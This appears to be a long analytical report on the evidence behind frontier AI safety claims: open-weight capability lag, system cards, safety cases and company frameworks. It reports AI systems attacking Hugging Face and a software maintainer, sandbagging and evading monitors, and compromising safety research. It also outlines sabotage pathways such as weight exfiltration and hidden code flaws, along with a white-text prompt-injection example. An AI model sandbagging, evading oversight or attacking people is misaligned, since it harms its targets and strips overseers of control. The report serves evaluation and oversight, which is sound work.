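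A developer can still delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave defenders a head start, but safeguards that depend on controlling access could last only until the weights were public.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.3. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2 and another model. If Epoch AI's lag also held for Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched its cybersecurity skills by about November. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

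This progress weakens the case for restricting such models, but less than Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. When Uren wrote, the best open models were still well short of the best closed ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Six months is also long enough to fix many flaws, as the Glasswing firms were doing. But a restriction that will become much less effective within a year is a poor basis for a certificate that lasts longer. Eventually, the defense has to be in the software that attackers would target.

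Stolen weights are likely to reach fewer people than open weights, but they may come from a more powerful model than any public one. A misuse claim about a closed model therefore assumes that its weights are not stolen. A certifier could state this as a condition and refer the buyer to separate evidence about host security.

Even when the developer keeps control, its safeguards may not keep up with its models. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In the quoted passage, he doesn't say what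 that standard is or how far short the classifiers fell, so an outsider can't check the decision.

The reasoning behind the pause is convincing, though. If a new model triples the harm someone could do with one answer that slips through, its filter has to let through a third as many to keep the expected harm the same. A filter that still stopped 99% of attempts would no longer be adequate.

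## What do model cards and system cards establish?

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders usually start there when they want to know how well a company's filters work. Unlike a FedRAMP certificate, a system card can contain evidence on all four questions (host security, capability, behavior and misuse). But the developer writes it, chooses most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

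### The original model card

System cards grew out of model cards, which were much shorter. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a standard record with each trained model, so that people choosing between models could compare them on fairness as well as the usual scores. They meant the record to be short, a page or two according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021).

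*“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine sections. The first two identify the model and its intended use. Others describe the training data, the test data and the metrics. A section on "factors" names the groups and conditions that might affect performance, and the "quantitative analyses" give the results for each. The last two sections cover ethical considerations, then caveats and recommendations. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), a developer might use the ethics section to report whether the model uses sensitive data, which risks the developer foresaw and how it reduced them.

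The results by group are the most important part of a model card. Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate figures for cultural, demographic and physical groups, and for combinations of them. Their two sample cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Suppose a smile detector correctly classifies 98% of faces from one group, which makes up 90% of the population, and 78% of faces from the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 96%, and a buyer who saw only that number would not know that the detector fails the smaller group eleven times as often as the larger one.

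A card like this mainly establishes how capable a model is for a stated use. Neither sample model could plan an attack or take actions on its own, so there was little reason to test for misuse or for behavior over long tasks. None of the card's nine sections covers the security of the computers running the model.

### How the cards grew

General-purpose models have no single intended use, so developers began to test for capabilities that a narrow model, such as a smile detector, doesn't have. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, described outside experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. The *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published in July 2025, also records OpenAI's decision to treat the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which activated extra safeguards. The original model card left readers to decide whether a model suited a purpose,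 while a system card usually also explains why the developer thought the model was fit to release.

Behavioral tests came to fill much of the rest of these cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, covered safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty, agents' safety and alignment. The company's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published four months later, ran to 319 pages. The November card for their successors includes a report by METR on the model's capabilities and an assessment of the model's own welfare, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's long reviews of system cards.

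### The GPT-6 Astra card, sorted

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the company's first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls "Critical". The table sorts some of the card's main contents under the four questions.

| Question | What the card covers | Who did the work | Version or setting | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host security | Encryption, access controls, isolation and monitoring | OpenAI, describing its own measures | OpenAI's internal systems | It has strengthened its protections |
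| Capability | Hacking skill | OpenAI assigned the rating | Astra with suitable tools and access | Astra is at the Critical level |
| Behavior | Obeying restrictions, honesty about its work, conduct in simulated jobs | OpenAI, AISI and Apollo Research, a safety lab | Simulated work, including replayed coding tasks | Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Misuse | Replies to harmful requests, resistance to attempts to defeat its training | Mainly OpenAI | Mostly Astra without its outer safeguards | Astra is much more robust than earlier models |

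The capability conclusion is that Astra, with the right tools and access, can at least sometimes find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The conclusion does not cover how reliably Astra does this.

The conclusion about Astra's behavior is relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misconduct with Astra as with Sol. The overview gives this ratio without the underlying rates. Sol was also one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, so doing better than Sol is not a demanding standard. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it alongside the evidence on evaluation awareness.

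OpenAI also tested whether monitors that read Astra's written reasoning would catch it misbehaving. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Because Astra was following instructions, these results show what it can do, not how often it would hide something on its own initiative. They still weaken the behavioral evidence, because a monitor that Astra can evade may miss failures in the other tests.

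For misuse, OpenAI ran its main tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) without the filters that protect its products, so the results cover only one layer of protection. In one test, automated attackers could adjust their strategy over several turns. OpenAI passed the model only if it withheld dangerous help in every one of a set number of attacks, which suits a risk where one successful attack is enough to cause harm.

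Another test covered prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads. A claimant might try it on the benefits agent by adding "approve this claim" in white text to a letter. OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, which reduces the failure rate from about one in 27 to about one in 480. But the attacks came from OpenAI's own automated attacker, and OpenAI used the same approach to train the model. The card also includes tests by an outside company, Gray Swan.

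OpenAI built its hardest conversation tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so many of the card's percentages don't estimate what a buyer would see. It also warns against comparing scores across cards because the tests and graders change, so a buyer can't use the cards to measure a company's progress from year to year.

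### What "safety" covers

OpenAI opens the Astra card with a "Safety Overview" of seven points. The first combines hacking skill, misuse, misaligned behavior and the protection of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also reports that Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", a claim about its replies to users, and, in a third point, that Astra has become harder to monitor. An agency could accept all three points and still not know whether the model is safe for its purpose.

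One of the card's measures is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's replies and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI applies it both to users who may be planning violence against others and to users who may harm themselves. The tests for users under 18 also cover emotional reliance on the model, a harm that the four questions leave out.

A measure of "alignment" can also combine separate questions. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it reported that the model's overall level of misaligned behavior was low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The measure included both deception by the model and cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it. A model that deceived less but cooperated more with misuse could therefore get the same score.

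### Host security in the cards

The Astra card gives the least evidence about host security. In the overview and the section on internal use, OpenAI reports that it encrypts saved copies of the model, restricts access to them, isolates its development work more strictly and monitors every task in which the model uses tools. The monitoring system can alert people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused projects that did not meet the new rules.

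These measures are sensible, and some also protect against the model itself, which matters after the Hugging Face attack. But the two sections report no results from attempts to steal the weights, such as how long hired testers tried or how far they got. OpenAI gives success rates for jailbreaks but only describes its defenses against theft. It has good reason to withhold some details, since a list of weak points would help thieves, but it could still publish an outside tester's general conclusion.

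The newer GPT-6.2 card has a section on security controls. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card places this section among the safeguards, along with protections against jailbreaks and unauthorized distillation, which means training a copycat model on another model's answers. Distilling a model requires an account but not breaking into a server, so strong host security might not prevent it.

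### One card for two products

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Some results apply to both products and others to only one.

Anthropic relied on this relationship for the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when it tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar. The inference is reasonable for the model's own tendencies, but it wouldn't work for misuse because the safeguards are different. It is also weaker when safeguards send some requests to another model, as Fable 5's did, because that other model writes the answer.

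Even the developer can confuse the two. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier pair, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Anyone who had already copied those figures into a purchasing file would have attributed the scores to the wrong product.

### Measuring the cards

The best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score AI companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although IBM scored 95. Part of the drop may be due to new indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The index covers everything that companies disclose, including their training data and computing power, not just their system cards. A high score doesn't mean that a company's models behave well.

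STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is closer to what a certifier needs. It covers tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, and asks developers to explain why a test is relevant to a threat, how they graded it, how hard they tried to elicit the capability, how people performed on the test, and how the results affected their conclusions. A reader could use those details to judge whether a low score is good evidence that the model lacks the capability. Following the standard does not show that a model is safe, because a developer could comply fully and report that its model is dangerous.

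Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. Outside testing doesn't fully solve this problem, because developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use confidential information. A reader who sees AISI and Apollo Research in a card's table of contents can tell that outsiders took part, but not how much freedom they had.

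*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because they depended on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use, and it found similar limits at the other two companies. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more about rival models and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, a review of an earlier OpenAI card, also found that Anthropic's cards cover many things missing from OpenAI's.

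Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic's card reported unfavorable results quietly, under a reassuring headline. In one test, AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. The card also reported weaker resistance to prompt injection and a decline in how the model handled the risk of self-harm. The AISI finding and Anthropic's overall rating of "low" can both be true, since an average over many behaviors can hide a sharp rise in one. After Mythos 5's attack on a real software maintainer in July, the AISI finding looks more useful than the average.

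The analysts also criticized a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Users may therefore get worse results than the card's scores suggest.

### Cards in federal purchasing

US agencies now have a formal use for these documents. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on buying "unbiased AI". The guidance implements a July 2025 executive order requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

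Under the guidance, agencies should ask a vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, materials that help users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies that need more can ask how the vendor trained the model, which instructions and filters it added, and how it tested for bias. A card therefore counts as part of the evidence about a model's behavior. The vendor can write all the minimum documents itself, so a complete file may contain no independent test.

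Having a card also doesn't show that a model is unbiased. The card might report a high score on BBQ, the bias test described earlier, but that score may mostly reflect good reasoning. An agency worried about political slant would learn more by writing its own questions for the model and reversing the political sides in half of them.

The vendor of the benefits agent may have built it on another company's model, such as OpenAI's Astra. The vendor could then send the agency OpenAI's card for Astra, but OpenAI didn't test the model with the vendor's instructions, the agency's files or the caseworkers' accounts. The agency could use the card to learn about known weaknesses and help decide what to test, but not to find out how often the finished agent invents a payslip.

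The agency should also save a dated copy of the card, because developers can revise it after publication. In September alone, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because of a misconfiguration, removed a chart from the section on how the model reasons about being graded, and added appendices about other products.

### Can self-reported evidence be worth anything?

Companies evaluate their own models in system cards. They choose which tests to publish, and they can lose customers over a bad result. This is a strong reason not to treat a card as a certificate.

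Companies do publish results that reflect badly on them. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-6.2 card that its new models more often failed to mention obstacles they met, that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined in some areas, and that Astra had become better at evading monitors in some tests. Such admissions are more credible than self-praise because the company had little to gain from inventing them.

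Publishing test results also lets readers dispute the conclusions. OpenAI reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz replied that the tests are probably becoming more misleading as models get better at recognizing them, so an unchanged score may mean that the models' actual alignment is worse. That argument depends on the published comparison, which a certificate containing only the word "passed" would leave out.

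Readers can catch only some of the errors in a system card. In February 2026, Anthropic had to correct its card for Opus 4.6, which said an earlier promise covered "all future models" above a certain capability. The promise covered only "all future frontier models", and anyone could have found the error by comparing the two public documents. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, which said the model was trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Anthropic had also used the public test questions. The scores were still valid because they came from a separate set that the model had not been trained on, but an outsider reading the card could not have known what was in the training data.

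The law gives companies another reason to be accurate. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims about products in general. A published card gives prosecutors and customers a fixed statement to compare with the facts. These laws work best against outright falsehoods. If the benefits vendor truthfully reported that its agent passed 99.8% of its payslip trials, but did not mention that every test file was neatly typed, a court might not find the statement deceptive, and the agency would still not expect the agent's errors on scanned forms.

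## What does a safety case establish?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A system card can report a test result and a reassuring conclusion without explaining how the result supports the conclusion, but a safety case has to explain it. To write one, the benefits vendor would have to justify using trials on neatly typed files to predict how the system will handle the scans that claimants send in.

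*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation and railways use them too. The regulator typically sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that its plant or aircraft meets it. AI researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2024.

### The parts of a safety case

The author starts with a top claim and breaks it into narrower sub-claims until each one is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. The steps between them rest on assumptions, for example that the sub-claims cover everything that matters. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine. A short case for the benefits agent might look like this:

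- **Top claim:** with a caseworker signing each decision, the agency wrongly refuses no more claims than it did before.
- **Sub-claims:** the agent drafts correct decisions from complete files, it asks for missing documents, and caseworkers catch most of the errors that remain.
- **Evidence:** 970 correct drafts in 1,000 past cases, 4,990 correct requests in 5,000 trials, and a trial in which testers planted errors in drafts.
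- **Assumption:** the test files resemble the ones that arrive every day.
- **Defeater:** after months of mostly correct drafts, caseworkers stop opening the files.

None of the vendor's four original claims was about whether caseworkers catch errors, and the agency might not have noticed that gap in a folder of test results. But the safety case's top claim covers only wrongful refusals, so the vendor could complete the case without mentioning a stolen mailbox or a dossier on a former partner.

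### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments for an AI system's safety into four types. The table matches them to the four questions about host security, capability, behavior and misuse.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Question it answers | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting | Capability | Behavior: the model did its best on the tests |
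| Control | The system couldn't cause the harm with its restrictions in place | Capability under restrictions, or misuse if the restrictions apply to users | Host security: nobody can remove the restrictions |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but reliably won't | Behavior | Capability: the model can't fake good behavior well enough to fool the testers |
| Deference | Credible AI advisors judge the system to be safe | Whichever question the advisors considered | The advisors' own capability and behavior |

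A control argument is that the measures around the model will prevent the harm even if the model is both capable and badly behaved.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the list as models improve. For manipulation, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that inability and control arguments both require the model's skill to stay below some threshold, so developers of a sufficiently advanced model will have only trustworthiness arguments left.

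The table also shows a risk of circular reasoning. An inability argument depends on a claim about the model's behavior, that it wasn't sandbagging, while a trustworthiness argument depends on a claim about its capability, that it can't deceive its testers. If a developer uses each argument to support the other, neither is established. Training the model on correct demonstrations, which restored hidden skills in the sandbagging contest, partly addresses this problem.

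### A hacking case from top to bottom

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument about hacking that a developer could fill in for its own model. It runs as follows:

1. **Top claim.** Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Kinds of attack.** The system would not help anyone carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of novel ones.
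3. **Risk models.** The developer describes conventional attacks by attacker, method and target. In the worked example, a technical person with no security expertise looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them.
4. **Proxy tasks.** Since nobody can run the test on a real power grid, the developer chooses hacking exercises that call for the same skills. The model must not raise the non-expert's score to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker.
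5. **Adequacy of the tasks.** Experiments with people, or expert opinion, show that the exercises and the pass mark predict success in real attacks.
6. **Test setups.** Some tests give the model to people, and others let it work as an agent, because an attacker could use it either way.
7. **Results.** The model stays below the pass mark. The developer adds evidence that the testers made no material errors and drew out the model's full ability.

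The developer begins with the easiest risk models. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the system can't help with a basic attack, it is unlikely to be dangerous in a harder one.

They also list defeaters, which are reasons the safety case's argument might fail. Testers under commercial pressure may choose exercises the model does badly on. A foreign intelligence service could train the model on a private collection of software flaws and draw out more skill than the testers did. Some attack methods are secret, so the developer may leave out a risk model it doesn't know about.

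The argument about novel attacks is much weaker. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so the developer shows that it will watch for new attacks, revise the safety case when one appears and take the model offline if necessary. A claim about what the model can do therefore rests on claims about the developer's procedures. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to this claim, without the argument that should connect them. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before the developer reacts, and that the developer would have strong reasons not to take the model offline. If the weights are open, the developer can't take it offline at all.

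### Why the leading models no longer qualify

An honest developer of a leading model would now have to stop at the second step, the claim that the system would not help with conventional attacks "even absent safeguards". Nobody could make that claim for Mythos Preview, which took over a simulated company network, or for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for hacking. A model that can carry out a whole attack gives a non-expert far more than an apprentice's skill.

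According to Goemans and colleagues, developers in 2024 relied largely on inability arguments, stated or unstated. Within two years, developers could no longer rely on them for hacking. A developer now has to argue that its filters and account checks stop attackers, as Anthropic must for Fable 5, or that it gives the model only to people who will use it for defense. Both arguments concern misuse potential and need evidence from safeguard tests.

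The template is still useful for weaker models. Its middle steps would also help developers of strong models, because describing the attackers, methods and targets shows what the filters have to stop.

### Anthropic's case about sabotage

The risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work depends on what the model would do, as well as what it can do. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in the company's series of reports on this risk, rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

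Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument with eight main claims about Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. It considers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organization will tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes significant harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might do deliberately poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or copy its own weights to outside computers.

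A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment that arise by accident in training. It estimates the risk from each by combining how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely that harm is to get past the company's defenses.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Chance of getting past the defenses |
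|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has seen examples, but expects little harm from them (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely; no rating for harm (Claim 3) | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the danger well enough, and claim 8 is that probably nobody planted misalignment on purpose. According to the post, the arguments for both are unsatisfying, and the argument for claim 7 amounts to little more than Anthropic having tried its best to think of pathways.

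Claim 1, which the post calls the most important, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate them. Several later claims depend on Anthropic having seen no severe sabotage, which would be weak evidence if a model could hide sabotage well. So this case about behavior depends on a claim about what the models can't do, and the evidence for that claim comes from tests that a model skilled at deception could fail on purpose.

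The earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 supported a similar claim partly by citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. That support weakens as models improve. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being detected. Astra is another company's model, but the result suggests that Claim 1 may not hold for much longer.

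The August report also missed evidence that bears directly on Claim 2, that known misalignment will do little harm. It covers events up to July 15, about two weeks before AISI noticed that Mythos 5 had attacked real people and organizations. According to the post, Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of those attacks when it published the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the report.

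Still, the attack doesn't prove the rating wrong, because Anthropic was rating the risk of catastrophe, and an attack on one software maintainer falls far short of that. For the same reason, the benefits agency can't take "low" to mean that a model seldom misbehaves; a model could invent payslips every day without affecting any of the eight claims.

Risk can rise while behavior improves. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" and also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does five times as much damage each time, its expected harm is two and a half times as high.

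### How doubts add up

If a conclusion depends on three independent premises and an assessor is 95% confident in each, the assessor should be about 86% confident in the conclusion (0.95³). With seven premises the figure falls to 70%, and with twenty to 36%.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this arithmetic to one promise in the hacking template, that the company can detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The promise has three parts: monitoring finds the attack within one day, the company revises its safety case within the next five, and the model goes offline within one more. It also depends on four assumptions: that the evidence for each of the three parts is sound, and that the parts together are enough. With made-up confidence levels of 60% to 90% for these seven components, confidence in the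 promise comes to about 17%. To reach 95%, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the promise is only a fragment of a full case.

The premises are rarely independent, which makes it harder to judge how likely the conclusion is to hold. The same overworked team might handle the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. If three premises are each 95% likely to hold, the conclusion is 95% likely to hold if they would all fail together for the same reason, and 85% likely if no two would ever fail together. An assessor who doesn't know how the failures are related can say only that the probability is between those figures. The assessor may also have overlooked the shared cause when estimating each premise, in which case all three estimates are too high.

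Dependence does more damage when a developer offers several lines of evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic supports Claim 3 in four ways:

- Earlier, similar models showed no severe misalignment of this kind.
- Models that Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave did so obviously.
- The training of the current models was unlikely to produce such misalignment.
- Its tests of the current models would probably have revealed it.

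The post considers the second line weak, and reports that the Hugging Face attack made Anthropic less confident in it.

Four lines of evidence can provide little more support than one if they share a weak premise. Suppose each line has a 20% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is only 0.16% (0.2⁴). But if there is also a 10% chance that the models can hide misalignment well, which would make all four wrong, that chance rises to about 10%, more than sixty times as high.

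Confidence in an argument also differs from the risk the argument describes. A developer might claim that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million and be 95% confident in its reasoning. If the true chance is one in a thousand whenever the reasoning is wrong, the overall chance is about one in 20,000 (0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001), roughly fifty times the claimed figure.

These calculations can mislead a buyer who compares two safety cases. Stating another uncertain assumption always lowers the total confidence, so the more thorough case may look worse, and a developer could improve its score by deleting a doubtful assumption. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying could improve a case. The attempt makes the developer consider which doubt matters most.

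### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Its two main premises were that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one.

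*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after spending about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether "the model" included its tools and memory. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant deployment to a research team or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

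The reviewers' best objection is to the premise about stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers gave two counterexamples in which nobody needed stealth to cause the harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes.

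The Knight Capital loss is a poor counterexample because it falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample because, although it was an accident, a scheming model with the same access could have caused it on purpose with the same single change.

The reviewers judged DeepMind's tests to be moderate evidence that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack stealth or situational awareness in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which could have spoiled both the stealth and the awareness tests. The reviewers also noted that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so DeepMind was working to build an ability that its safety case relied on the model lacking.

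Safety engineers in other industries usually list the hazards first and then argue about each one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls it surprising that an argument that a model is unable to scheme omits the list of hazards, though a larger safety case that includes the argument can supply it.

### Arguing toward a chosen conclusion

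The developer who writes a safety case wants to release the model, and it picks the top claim before looking for reasons to believe it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see a similar danger in what is known in safety assurance as "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision somebody has already made. They add that AI safety cases concentrate too much on testing a finished model. An aircraft, in their view, is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests.

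Defenders of safety cases reply that stating claims explicitly exposes omissions. The DeepMind review supports this. A checklist entry such as "stealth tests: passed" would have been accurate but would have hidden the assumption that severe harm requires stealth. The reviewers could challenge that assumption because DeepMind had written it down. They praised the case for being more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model.

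The reply is convincing only when somebody hostile to the conclusion reads the case. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, which is long for a company in a hurry to release a model. Explicit claims also help less with dangers nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues assume several of their template's completeness claims without evidence, and consider this kind of uncertainty perhaps the hardest problem for AI safety cases.

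Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But a weaker version worked in the DeepMind review, where the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe and wrote three counter-cases. Those reviewers also recommend working out the main dangers before reading the developer's list. The benefits agency could do this cheaply by asking a few experienced caseworkers to write down how the agent might lead them to refuse a valid claim, before they see the vendor's case.

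## What do company safety frameworks establish?

A safety case can take months to write and review, so a developer needs a rule for deciding which models are dangerous enough to warrant one. The large AI companies publish such rules in safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards and security required at different levels of model capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a framework, including Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

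Company safety frameworks address catastrophes rather than everyday faults such as invented payslips. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers harms on the scale of existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

### From a threshold to a safeguard

A typical framework works in five steps:

1. The company describes how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group make a biological weapon.
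2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which that danger becomes serious.
3. It tests each new model for the skill, ideally with a safety margin.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards against misuse and certain protections for the model's weights.
5. If it can't provide them, it delays the model's development or release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the core of this as an "if-then" relationship between a measure of risk and a measure of control. For example, a company might decide that if a model doubles the share of beginners who complete a dangerous laboratory task, its filters must withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack. The company should also explain why 1,000 hours is enough, which is much harder than choosing the number.

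The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to release a model whose abilities were well short of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic could also release a model that had passed a threshold, provided it had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

The rule depends on the quality of the tests behind it. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. By February 2026, it was increasingly difficult for the company to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the assessments were more subjective than it wanted.

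OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each dangerous capability it tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in its unreleased model Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that samples every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to computing costs. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

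OpenAI was right to act before it had proof, since a test shows only the least that a model can do. But it had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what that model could do. That mistake about capability led OpenAI to leave off monitoring, which is mainly a precaution against bad behavior.

### Three frameworks side by side

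The table compares the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force in late 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building. It still used the existing thresholds to rate Astra in September.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 (April 2026) |
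|---|---|---|---|
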